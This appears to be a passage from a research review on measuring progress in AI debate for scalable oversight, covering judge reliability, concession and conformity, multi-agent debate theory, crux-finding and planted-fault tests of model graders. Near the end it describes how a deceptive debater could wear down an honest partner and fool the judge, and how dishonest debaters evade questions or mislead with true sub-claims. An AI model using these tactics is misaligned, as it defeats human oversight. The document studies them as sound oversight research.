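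The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and human reviewers settled the other 352. Because failures were uncommon, two judges who each failed 18.2% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.65. The judges disagreed most about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, which accounted for 67.8% of the failures. They disagreed on 29% and 30% of these models' defences, respectively, compared with less than 5% for every other model.

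There are reasons to be careful with the results for Llama and Claude. Llama often didn't follow the required answer format, so the judges were partly scoring a formatting error. Claude was judging its own work, though GPT-5.4 marked Claude's defences as insufficient about as often as Claude did.

Defences that failed usually did so because their grounds were insufficient, and almost never because they were irrelevant. Defences with weak grounds hedged more than the others but were similar in length, with a median of 738 words compared with 767 for those with strong grounds. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" made up 1.34% of the words in the weak group and 0.88% in the others, or about ten per 750 words compared with seven. Expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27.1% of the weak defences and 18.7% of the others. Outright self-contradiction was rare, at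 2.1% of all cells.

The similar lengths suggest that the judges were not simply rewarding longer answers. The hedging result is harder to interpret, because a model might hedge to escape a question it can't answer, or because the dilemma is uncertain and a new consideration deserves some weight. Henselmans and colleagues say their scoring can't distinguish the two. They also searched for explicit concessions, such as "you're right", but found none in 96.7% of the defences.

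Models also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justification they gave the reader, by about 0.02 to 0.04 points on most criteria. The procedure may partly explain this difference, because models could see both texts when defending their reasoning but only one when defending their justification.

This experiment tests one model answering questions from a list, with no opponent and no follow-up questions. If System A had to defend A1 this way, it could answer the coincidence question by saying that the treatment is designed to kill algae and that the fall came soon afterwards. Nobody would mention the second reservoir or the counts from mid-May. The method could still supplement a debate, for example by asking each side, after the last turn, the questions nobody had raised.

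### What a coverage score depends on

The choice of question list can affect coverage more than anything the debaters do. Chang and Chang give five questions for arguments from correlation to cause: whether the correlation is real, whether a third factor could produce both things, whether causation could run in reverse, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether the relation would survive an intervention. A1's dates rule out reverse causation, and a treatment meant to kill algae has a plausible mechanism. The correlation question is also answered, which makes three out of five. System A's coverage at the end of the debate is 0.60 with this list and 0.33 with the shorter one, because the longer list has more easy questions.

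An annotator might also read A1 under a different scheme, as an argument from cause to effect: this treatment generally reduces algae, the operators applied it, and so it reduced the algae here. Calvo Figueras and Agerri give two questions for that scheme, about how strong the generalisation is and whether other factors could be interfering. System A offers no evidence about how well the treatment usually works and never addresses the "something else" in B3, so its coverage is zero.

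Some arguments need more than one list of questions. Chang and Chang give the example of someone who says schools should fund music to raise mathematics scores, because students who take music lessons score higher in mathematics. The speaker argues from correlation to cause, and then from the supposed effect to a policy. A scorer who used only the list for arguments from correlation to cause would not ask whether mathematics tutoring would be cheaper.

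Grading each answer may make the result depend less on the list of critical questions than counting answers does. Henselmans and colleagues found similar scores across the common argument schemes, including the one with the most critical questions. But about 70% of the texts used that scheme, in which a speaker recommends an action because it serves some value, so the evidence about the others was limited.

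Both sides also need to be scored. B1 is an argument from analogy, because it uses one reservoir to draw a conclusion about another. Its critical questions are whether the cases are similar in the respects that matter, whether there are relevant differences, and whether there is a counter-analogy. In A3, System A points out a relevant difference, and System B answers it in B3. Nobody shows that the reservoirs are otherwise alike or looks for a counter-analogy, so a strict scorer would give B1 a coverage of 1/3. That ties with A1, although System B has the better case. The scores tie because coverage counts each question equally, even though System B answered the question in dispute and the one answered about A1 was never in doubt.

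A general list can also lead a scorer to miss a specific omission. The missing May counts from the treated reservoir come under the question about coincidence, but the table already marks that question as raised, so a scorer would have no reason to look further. Even a list written for a particular text can be incomplete. In the shared task, the winning system's score rose from 50.0% to 67.6% after people read the questions that matched nothing on the reference list. A different team would have won on the automatic scores alone.

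Finally, a debater can answer a question without settling it. System A might have answered the third question by saying that it had considered other factors and that none explained the fall as well as the treatment. A simple count of answers would include this, but a judge who scored the grounds for each answer should mark it down because it gives no evidence. The same judge might also mark down a more honest answer, such as "The treatment may have contributed, but the algae could have been declining already", if judges penalise hedging regardless of the reason for it.

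One safeguard is to call a question settled only if the other side accepts the answer or has had a chance to reply and failed to defeat it. A3's answer about the channel fails this test because B3 defeats it. B3's evidence about mid-May hasn't passed it yet either, because the debate ended before System A could respond.

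## Did the debaters change position or narrow their disagreement?

Suppose the reservoir debate had a seventh turn in which System A accepted that the treatment did not cause the fall. Most readers would count this as progress, because the weekly counts in B3 are a good reason to change sides. But System A could have made the same concession right after B2, which only repeats an earlier argument, or because two more systems had joined the debate and sided with System B. The change of position would look the same in all three cases, but only in the first would it be based on new evidence.

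### Concession and conformity

A debater concedes when it changes position in response to a good argument, and conforms when it changes because others disagree, whatever their reasons. An experimenter can tell the two apart by varying what the debater sees. Qian describes an experiment by Hao and colleagues (2026) in which models reconsidered a question alone, after reading only the others' answers, or after reading their full reasoning. If models switch as often after reading only the answers as after reading the full reasoning, the arguments probably had little effect on their positions.

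A model that switches its answer only to match the majority adds no reason to the transcript, so the question is no better argued than before. The switch can still be sensible, because when four equally capable models agree and a fifth does not, the fifth is usually wrong.

Fixed sides make it harder to interpret whether debaters changed position or narrowed their disagreement. In most oversight debates, the experimenters assign each debater an answer, and a debater that conceded would lose. System A may keep defending the treatment because B3 failed to convince it or because it was assigned that side, and the transcript would be the same. A lack of concessions in such a debate is therefore no evidence that the arguments were weak.

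A reader can learn a bit more from smaller concessions. B3 never denies that treated water flows into the second reservoir, and argues only that the flow cannot explain the fall there. This concession could still be tactical, since a debater may give up a minor point to look fair. An experimenter could also show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model with no assigned side and ask for its answer after each turn. As with the judge, this would measure how a reader's belief changes, not how a debater's does.

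### Five measures of the same debates

Models in a multi-agent debate can usually change their answers. In Qian's experiment, the models first answered an opinion question from a survey on their own, then took turns replying to one another. With each reply, a model labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, chose again from the survey's options, and restated its position in a paragraph. The other models saw only the reply. For each turn, Qian told the model to seek common ground (friendly) or to stress-test the other's position (hostile), or gave no instruction about tone.

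| What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement the model reported | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies with friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% with hostile ones |
| Agreement in the text of the reply, as rated by an outside model | Matched the reported level in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Change of option after a turn, in two-model debates | 4.1–5.2% of turns |
| Probability of the option the model already held | Rose from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling |
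| First option compared with last | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The tone instructions changed what the models wrote far more than what they chose. Even with hostile instructions, models rarely opposed each other openly, and they labelled only 9 of 7,797 replies "strongly disagree". Two copies of the same model mostly moved to "leaning agree" (71.3% of hostile replies), while paired models from different developers reported "leaning disagree" more often than copies did (43.7% against 12.0%). Counts of expressed agreement and disagreement in a transcript may therefore reflect the prompt and the choice of models.

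Explicit concessions were a much better sign of a real change. When a model strongly agreed with another model's criticism of its position, it changed its answer in all 35 cases where both models came from the same family, but in only 11 of 20 where the pair came from the mixed group. These exchanges made up less than 3% of the turns Qian examined but about half of all the changes. Part of the link is unsurprising, because the model wrote its agreement label and its new answer together.

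Qian describes one concession in which a model changed its position because the other pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first had not considered. This kind of change should count as progress.

The final answers were stable partly because many pairs probably had little to argue about. With no instruction about tone, models strongly agreed with 64.7–92.4% of the messages they answered. Models also tended to stick with what they had already written. Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% before it had an answer of its own to read, and 93.0% afterwards. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, not to the debate.

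Qian also privately instructed one model to oppose whatever it was replying to. The share of models that answered with "leaning disagree" rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The opposition did weaken one model's support for its own reasons. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier paragraph 6.76 after reading neutral filler and 5.54 after reading the forced objection, while Inkling's rating barely changed.

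Counting changed answers misses cases where a debater improves its argument but keeps its answer. In one debate, two models both rejected the statement that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. One challenged two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other kept its answer but accepted both corrections and revised its paragraph, which left its position better argued.

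Qian's questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have changed their minds more often.

### Why the average belief may stay the same

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical reason why multi-agent debate might not make models more accurate. Their model of a debate makes these assumptions:

- Each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.)
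- In each round, the agent draws an answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs.
- It then reads its neighbours' answers from the previous round and adds one to an answer's weight for each neighbour who gave it.
- The neighbours' average belief in the right answer equals the agent's own, as it does when identical agents all read one another.

Let p<sub>t</sub> be the agent's belief in the right answer after round t. Under these assumptions,

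E[p<sub>t</sub> | everything up to round t − 1] = p<sub>t−1</sub>,

so the expected belief after the next round is the same as the belief now. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

For example, suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the only wrong answer a weight of 2. Its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It now hears one answer from another agent with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the answer is right, and the belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6. The average is

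0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

Agreement can grow without any gain in expected accuracy. Suppose two agents with these weights hear the same answer from a third. Their chance of giving matching answers rises from 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) to 53.3% on average, while each agent's expected belief in the right answer stays at 0.6. Over many rounds, the agents can drift towards a consensus that is no more likely to be right than any one of them was at the start.

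Agents in the model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a "no" backed by the weekly counts in B3 carries as much weight as a "yes" backed by the repetition in A2. The theorem is perhaps best read as a description of pure conformity and a baseline for experiments. If accuracy rises from round to round, something other than counting answers must be responsible.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of five copies of a small model stayed roughly flat across rounds on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote on the agents' initial answers was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern (72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%). A flat average is consistent with the theorem but doesn't prove that agents ignored the arguments, since persuasion toward right and wrong answers could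 also cancel out.

Another of their tests suggests that agents often abandoned right answers. When the experimenters locked in each agent's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Locking requires an answer key, so it can't be used in a real debate. It also preserves lucky guesses, so on a benchmark with only a few options per question, repeated guessing alone would raise accuracy.

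### Confidence and critique

Two replies from 2026 keep most of this model but give better answers more weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others take that into account. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises.

Suppose that in the earlier example a right answer adds 1.5 to its weight and a wrong one adds only 0.5. The agent's belief becomes 4.5/6.5 with probability 0.6 and 3/5.5 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.634. If wrong answers are the more confident ones, and so add 1.5 while right ones add 0.5, the average falls to 0.566, so confidence helps only to the extent that it correlates with correctness.

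Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state their confidence accurately and to take into account the confidence other debaters stated. They also started each debate with a more varied set of answers, selected from ten candidates. The combination beat an ordinary majority vote in all 16 comparisons across the two models and eight sets of questions. A fairer comparison is with models that had the same varied start and were trained to revise their answers, but without the reward for accurate confidence. The confidence-trained models won 15 of those 16 comparisons, mostly by two points or less.

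Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add what they call private critique, the agent's own assessment of the arguments it has read. In their version of the model, the expected belief after a round is

p<sub>t−1</sub> + δ / (S + C),

where S is the agent's total weight before the round and C is the weight added during it. δ measures how much more of the critique's weight goes to the right answer than the agent's current belief would predict. If the agent in the example also adds one unit of critique, and 0.8 of it goes to the right answer on average, then δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. S is 5 and C is 2, so the expected belief rises from 0.600 to 0.629. With the same δ, later rounds would add less and less, because S keeps growing.

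To improve this critique, they had a model solve a problem several times, showed it two of its conflicting solutions, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer after reading both. With ordinary training, five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base scored an average of 0.6 percentage points lower when they debated for one round than when they voted straight away. After the debate training, the copies scored 4.9 points higher when they debated (61.6%, compared with 56.7% for voting straight away). All four benchmarks were mathematical, so the result may not carry over to questions like the one about the reservoir, where nobody can check the final answer to provide a reward.

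Even after the training, accuracy generally rose for a few rounds and then declined. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that agents who read the same messages start making the same mistakes, which weakens the final vote. In their formula, N agents whose answers have correlation ρ are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

### More rounds and harmful switches

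*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports little benefit from extra rounds. Accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as debates got longer, and on a set of mathematics problems it fell slightly after the first rounds. Adding agents generally helped more than adding rounds. Making agents oppose each other could lower accuracy substantially. With Llama 3.1 8B, a method that assigns one agent to challenge the other averaged 38.2% on seven text benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for a single direct answer and 53.9% for a cooperative debate.

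Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer during the debate but the final step missed it. The remaining 18 included cases where a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus. Since the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often debate corrects mistakes.

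In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tracked how individual models changed their answers in groups of three small models. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models with the right answer were most likely to switch to a wrong one when no other model agreed with them, which suggests conformity. Telling the models they would earn a payoff for correct answers didn't significantly reduce these switches, and in many cases they became more frequent.

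Raw counts of switches can mislead because a capable group has more right answers to lose. Suppose 80 of 100 agents start out right. If 10% of those switch to a wrong answer and 30% of the other 20 correct themselves, the group loses eight right answers and gains six, even though wrong agents were three times as likely to correct themselves as right agents were to switch to a wrong answer. A scorer should report both rates as well as the totals.

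In this experiment, debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in all ten groups on common-sense questions, though in a few by less than a point. It also lowered accuracy in seven of the ten groups on a broad test of knowledge, where the largest drop was 12 points. On school mathematics, accuracy improved in six of the ten groups. Wynn and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may abandon correct answers less often.

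### Letting the debaters look for the crux

Debaters can also make progress by working out exactly what they disagree about. If they find a crux, a point that would change at least one side's answer if it were settled, they know what evidence to look for even if neither has changed position.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, built a procedure around this idea. They define a crux as a disputed premise, step of reasoning or smaller question that they extract from the mismatch between two arguments. Two models answer a hard multiple-choice question separately, and the experimenters keep the questions on which exactly one of them is right. Each turn then goes as follows:

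1. Each model reads the previous exchange and identifies a crux.
2. It reconsiders how confident it is in each answer.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's.
4. It writes a new argument.

The discussion ends when the models agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the transcript and judges the answer. In the standard debates used for comparison, each model must defend its original answer for all five turns.

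Judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate, averaged over three benchmarks, two pairs of models and two judges. The advantage ranged from 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 21.3 with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With stronger judges, tested only on the first pair, debate did slightly better.

Disagreement resolution looks better when compared with debate than with some other baselines. When the two models wrote their arguments without reading each other's, judges were right 57.0% of the time. A judge who always believed the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, though a real supervisor might not know which model was stronger. The results on a rebalanced set of questions, where each model in a pair was right about half the time, are more convincing. The twelve results on that set average about 59% for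 disagreement resolution and 42% for debate. Always believing the same model would have given about 50%, so the discussion itself seems to have helped.

It is less clear that finding cruxes was the reason. The models in disagreement resolution looked for a crux and were also free to change their answers, while the models in the debates did not look for one and had to keep their answers. Permission to concede might account for most of the difference.

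The judge also had little effect on the outcome. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of the discussions, and in a check with GPT-4o mini as the judge, it accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the right answer. Most of the errors came from the models agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They assume that the models are generally trying to find the truth. A deceptive model could hold its position until an honest partner gave in, and the judge would probably accept the result.

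The models' stated confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues scored it with the squared error used in the Brier score and got about 0.1 when a model ended a turn with the right answer and 0.5 when it ended with the wrong one. A model would get roughly those scores by claiming to be 70% sure every time. Such confidence would be of little use in the weighted debates that Zhu and colleagues propose, which may be why they had to train models to give more useful confidence estimates.

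### The crux of the reservoir debate

Neither debater in the reservoir debate changes sides, but their disagreement narrows. The transcript contains no explicit agreement, so the next table lists the points each side left unchallenged, which is weaker evidence that they agree.

| After | Newly stated and never disputed | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The 40% fall after the treatment | Whether the algae would have declined anyway |
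| A3 | The 38% fall in the second reservoir | Whether treated water caused that fall |
| B3 | The flow of treated water between the reservoirs | When the fall began |

A2 and B2 change nothing in the table. By the end, the crux is when the algae began to decline, especially in the treated reservoir. If weekly counts there showed a decline from mid-May, System A would have to abandon its answer or weaken it to the claim that the treatment sped up a decline that had already begun. If the counts held steady until 1 June, System B would lose much of its case, because whatever was reducing the algae in the second reservoir would not have been reducing them in the treated one.

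System B deserves most of the credit for this because it was the first to mention any date before the treatment, in turn B3. But it gave dates only for the second reservoir, so the debaters came close to the crux without stating it.

A scorer could check a proposed crux by asking a model with no assigned side how it would answer under each possible finding. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 if the decline in the treated reservoir began in mid-May and 0.8 if it began in June. The gap of 0.7 makes the date a strong candidate. After B3, the same model might give 0.2 whether or not a channel joins the reservoirs, because the flow can't explain a decline that began before the treatment. The channel was relevant to the answer after A3 but stopped being relevant two sentences into B3. Models don't always respond to evidence as they predict they will, so when the finding is available, the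 scorer should supply it and see whether the answer changes.

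## Can a rubric grader recognise progress?

The measures described so far each look at one aspect of a debate, and most require someone to list the arguments first. In rubric grading, a person or a model reads the whole transcript and scores it for several qualities, such as clarity or relevance. A single grader could notice both the repetition in A2 and the rebuttal in B3. Whether the scores reflect either depends on which qualities are in the rubric and whether the grader follows it.

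### Progress and presentation

*InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each side of a debate on six items and averages them to get a total. A model gives marks from 0 to 1 for emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance to the topic. The fifth item is the share of factual claims that a web search supports. For the sixth, logical validity, a model translates the argument into formal logic and checks whether the conclusions follow from the premises. *R-Debater* (2025) later used the same rubric to score single turns.

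None of the six rubric items measures what a turn adds to earlier ones, so A2 could do well on all of them. It is clear, on topic and factually accurate. It might even pass the logic test, because the translation can add premises that the original argument never states. In a worked example about junk food in schools, the translation adds the premise that anything causing health issues should be banned. With a similar premise about treatments and algae, A2's conclusion would follow too.

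The balance of items also affects what a debater learns from the score. Wang and colleagues trained copies of a small model on one item at a time, starting from a version that scored 0.649 in total. Training on emotional appeal raised the total to 0.663, and training on any other single item lowered it. Training on logical validity lowered it most, to 0.542, because the model's marks for logic rose slightly while its marks for presentation and relevance fell much more.

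Three people with debating experience rated 100 debates on the same six items, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the automatic total. The correlation for Debatrix, an earlier model judge, was 0.39. But the raters used the same definitions as the model, and debates were rated again when the raters differed too much. The result shows that the model applies this rubric somewhat as people do, but not that the rubric measures good debate. Agreement was weakest on the items closest to substance, at 0.34 for logical validity and 0.23 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.45 for emotional appeal.

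Touché (2025), a competition for argumentation software, used four criteria based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation:

- Quantity: the reply contains at least one argument, and at most one attack and one defence.
- Quality: the reply rests on arguments that the system retrieved from a database.
- Relation: the reply is coherent with the conversation.
- Manner: the reply is clear.

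The four Touché tests differ from Grice's own maxims, in which quantity means giving as much information as the listener needs and quality means telling the truth. B2 could pass all four, since it makes one clear argument from the available data and fits the conversation. A test based on Grice's version of quantity might have detected the repetition, because anyone who has read B1 learns nothing from B2.

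Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, come closer to a rubric for progress. They tell debaters that the judge will value tests that could settle the question, new contributions and a willingness to accept the other side's valid points, and will penalise repetition. However, they instruct the judge only to pick the answer most likely to be correct. The announced penalty for repetition may still influence what the debaters write. Rahman and colleagues likewise told their debaters that they would earn points for exposing logical flaws in the other side's arguments.

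| Rubric | Items about progress | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | Emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement, relevance, factual accuracy, logical validity |
| Touché | Relation, part of quantity | Quality, manner |
| Chen and colleagues, as told to debaters | Decisive tests, new contributions, accepting valid points | Verified quotations, accurate confidence |
| Chen and colleagues, for grading debaters' behaviour | Redundancy | Fabricated evidence, overconfidence |

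Using the rubric in the last row, Chen and colleagues found mostly fabricated evidence and overconfidence when debaters competed, and mostly redundancy when they sought consensus. Lai gave a model judge scales for development and engagement, which also concern progress. A rubric also has to suit the rules of the debate. Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede, so an item for accepting the other side's case would have been uninformative.

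### Do model judges rate speeches as people do?

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, made the most thorough comparison of human and model ratings. They used 631 opening speeches, averaging 614 words, on 76 topics. Human experts gave 152, and six automatic systems from 2021 or earlier produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues then gave 23 models nearly the same instructions.

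They measured agreement in two ways. One was a weighted Cohen's kappa, calculated by replacing one member of each pair of human raters with a model. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B did better. The other was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between a model's scores and the average human ratings. Larger models generally did better on tau, and the better group scored above 0.5. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly on both measures, but size didn't fully explain the results, since OpenAI's o3 also did worse than expected.

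The models matched people's rankings of the speeches more closely than their scores. Strong judges gave lower scores than people overall, especially to machine-made speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the average people gave them. The gap between the experts and GPT-2 was therefore about 2.5 points in Qwen-72B's scores and less than one point in people's. Such a judge can identify the better of two speeches but greatly exaggerate the difference between them. This matters for measuring progress because a scorer may need to measure how much a turn improved a debate, as well as whether it did.

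Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches of up to 600 words. Five strong judges from different model families all rated them above the human experts' speeches. The judges' preference for their own writing can't explain the whole result, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the OpenAI judge. Presentation might explain more of it. The experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. Llama's explanations of its ratings described the GPT-4.1 speeches as the most coherent and clear. No people rated these speeches, so human listeners might have preferred the experts.

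The larger limitation for measuring progress is that every speech was an opening speech, so a judge could match the human ratings perfectly without having to detect whether a speaker answered an objection.

### Planting faults in the reservoir debate

We can test what a grader detects by deliberately damaging a transcript and checking whether the score changes as it should. Suppose a rubric for the reservoir debate has two items about progress. The first is the share of turns after the opening that add a fact, reason or objection, which is three out of five. The second is the share of objections that the other side later addresses. A3 addresses B1 and B3 addresses A3, but the debate ends before anyone can address B3, so this share is two out of three. The grader also reports which side is ahead.

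| Edit | New material | Objections addressed | Side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.67 | B |
| Repeat B3 as a seventh turn | 0.50 | 0.67 | B |
| Swap A2 and B2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | B |
| Swap A3 and B3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | B |
| Delete B2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | B |
| Delete B3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A |
| Replace B3 with an evasion | 0.40 | 0.50 | A |

The two deletions are most useful when compared. Deleting B2 removes 150 words and no argument, while deleting B3 removes 60 words and puts System A ahead. A grader whose score falls more when B2 is deleted than when B3 is deleted is probably responding to length.

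The two swaps can also be compared. Swapping the two restatements, A2 and B2, should make almost no difference. Swapping A3 and B3 keeps every word of the debate, but System B now rejects an explanation that nobody has offered yet, and System A then offers it without mentioning the weekly counts. The evidence still favours System B, but the two sides no longer answer each other.

B3 could be replaced with a 60-word evasion about how complicated water systems are and how carefully someone should study the channel. Marks for clarity and relevance might not change. A grader whose scores change when B3 is deleted, but not when it is replaced with the evasion, is detecting that a reply exists without checking its content. A grader using Govier's criteria, which Henselmans and colleagues applied to single answers, should detect the evasion because it gives no grounds for rejecting A3.

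The six-item rubric from Wang and colleagues would miss some of these edits even with a perfect grader. System B's measurements are all accurate, so deleting B3 would leave its share of true facts at 100%. The formula also averages the scores from each round, so reordering the rounds would change the result only if it changed how the grader marked each one.

Model scores vary between runs, so an experimenter should grade each version several times and ideally plant the same kinds of fault in many debates.

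### What published tests have found

Several research groups have tested model judges with planted edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) separates edits that should change a judge's decision from edits that should not, such as paraphrases and new formatting. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes shuffled sentences, missing endings and altered numbers. Altered numbers would also be useful in the reservoir test. Changing 38% to 8% throughout would barely affect the style or length, but it would ruin System B's comparison, because an 8% fall elsewhere can't explain a 40% fall here.

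*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to judging a whole debate. It uses generated pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. The seven kinds of flaw include evasion, self-contradiction, poor organisation and forgetting an earlier instruction. The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. The two conversations are separate texts, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the passage where they differ.

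The 21 judges varied widely in skill. Tang and colleagues rated them with a version of the Elo system that also rates the conversation pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 and gpt-oss-20b last with 762. Under the rating formula, if the best judge gets a pair right half the time, the worst would get it right about once in a thousand attempts. Rewriting the instructions in four ways did not bring Claude Opus 4.7 up to the level of the older Opus 4.6, so replacing a poor judge may work better than rewording its prompt.

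Weaker judges also tended to call every flaw an evasion. The worst judge reported evasion 41.6 percentage points more often than it occurred. Such a judge would appear to pass the evasion test in the reservoir debate, so the experimenter should also check how often it reports evasion in turns that directly answer the other side.

The model that plants the faults should not be the one under test. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the original conversations and ranked second as a judge. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The ranking of judges also changed somewhat when they scored each conversation from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two (the rank correlation was 0.81). A judge that can pick the undamaged reservoir debate from a pair may not give the damaged one a lower score when it rates them separately.

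An experimenter can also edit the rubric instead of the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which a model rewrote each grading criterion for 1,000 medical conversations to mean the opposite. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdicts, but the judge tested did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by one model and 32.2% for those written by another. The experimenters checked the reversed criteria by hand, so bad rewrites probably don't explain most of the failures. The judge seems to have relied largely on its own impression of the answer.

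This is a serious concern for any rubric that penalises repetition. A grader might mark B2 down for being dull, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the instruction worked. To check, the experimenter could tell the grader to reward repetition instead. B2's mark should then go up if the grader is following the instruction.

### When graders agree

When researchers have no answer key, they often treat agreement between graders as a sign that the grades are right. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) tested this assumption on the Touché debates, where human annotators had already marked whether each reply met each criterion. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI served as graders. Their scores correlated with one another at roughly 0.65 to 0.91 on the quantity, quality and relation criteria.

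Yet all six models did worse overall than the organisers' baseline, which had an average F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.64 for the best model. The baseline had 100% recall on every criterion, as a program would if it passed every reply. If it did, its 24% precision for quality is the share of replies that deserved to pass. Only 15% to 18% of the replies that the models passed for quality deserved it, so a reply they passed was less likely to meet the criterion than one picked at random. For manner, the models' precision was 51% to 52%, the same as passing every reply would give.

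The models may have made the same mistake on quality because they lacked the same information. To apply this criterion, a grader has to compare the reply with the arguments the system retrieved. Miyaguchi and Johnston print the prompt with some passages omitted, and the printed text has places for the issue, argument and counter-argument, but none for the retrieved material. Graders who can't see the evidence can still agree about which replies sound well supported.

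In one debate, the simulated user argued that the Earth is round, and the system was supposed to argue the other side. Instead, it agreed with the user and added evidence, such as the different stars visible from each hemisphere. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria because it argued for the wrong side, while all six models passed it on all four. The reply did break the rules, but a scorer judging whether the debate had moved towards the truth might reasonably agree with the models, so the annotators and the models may partly have been grading different things.

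Combining graders doesn't reliably remove their shared errors. Miyaguchi and Johnston tried a statistical method that estimates each grader's accuracy from its agreement with the others. When the graders were all large models, the method ranked the debating systems almost exactly as a plain average did. Sternlicht and colleagues found that combining their strong judges made no difference, while combining three weak ones helped slightly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that panels of judges usually do better than single judges, but that letting judges debate one another often makes them worse.

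Regrading the same text under different conditions can at least expose an unstable verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a six-condition design in which a judge compares two answers in both orders under each of a standard, a strict and an evidence-first rubric. If its verdict changes across conditions, the judge is unreliable on that pair.

The experimenter knows what each planted edit changed, so doesn't need the graders to agree. If six graders all still put System B ahead after B3 is deleted, all six missed that A3 is now unanswered. But the edits test only for faults that someone thought to plant. A grader could respond correctly to every edit in the table and still overlook the missing May counts.

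## Can a debate score well on these measures and still mislead?

Planted faults are useful for testing a grader because the experimenter knows where they are. In a real debate, a dishonest debater may build an argument with a flaw that nobody, not even that debater, can find. Researchers encountered this problem in debates between people, after dealing with some simpler tricks.

### Evasion

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people in place of AI systems. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form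 debates were unreliable even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters often avoided committing themselves. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Some dishonest debaters also broke the problem down into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer.

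The dishonest debater's new question about the iceberg would raise a novelty score. A record of which questions each side had answered would be a better measure, because it would show that the honest debater's question was still open.

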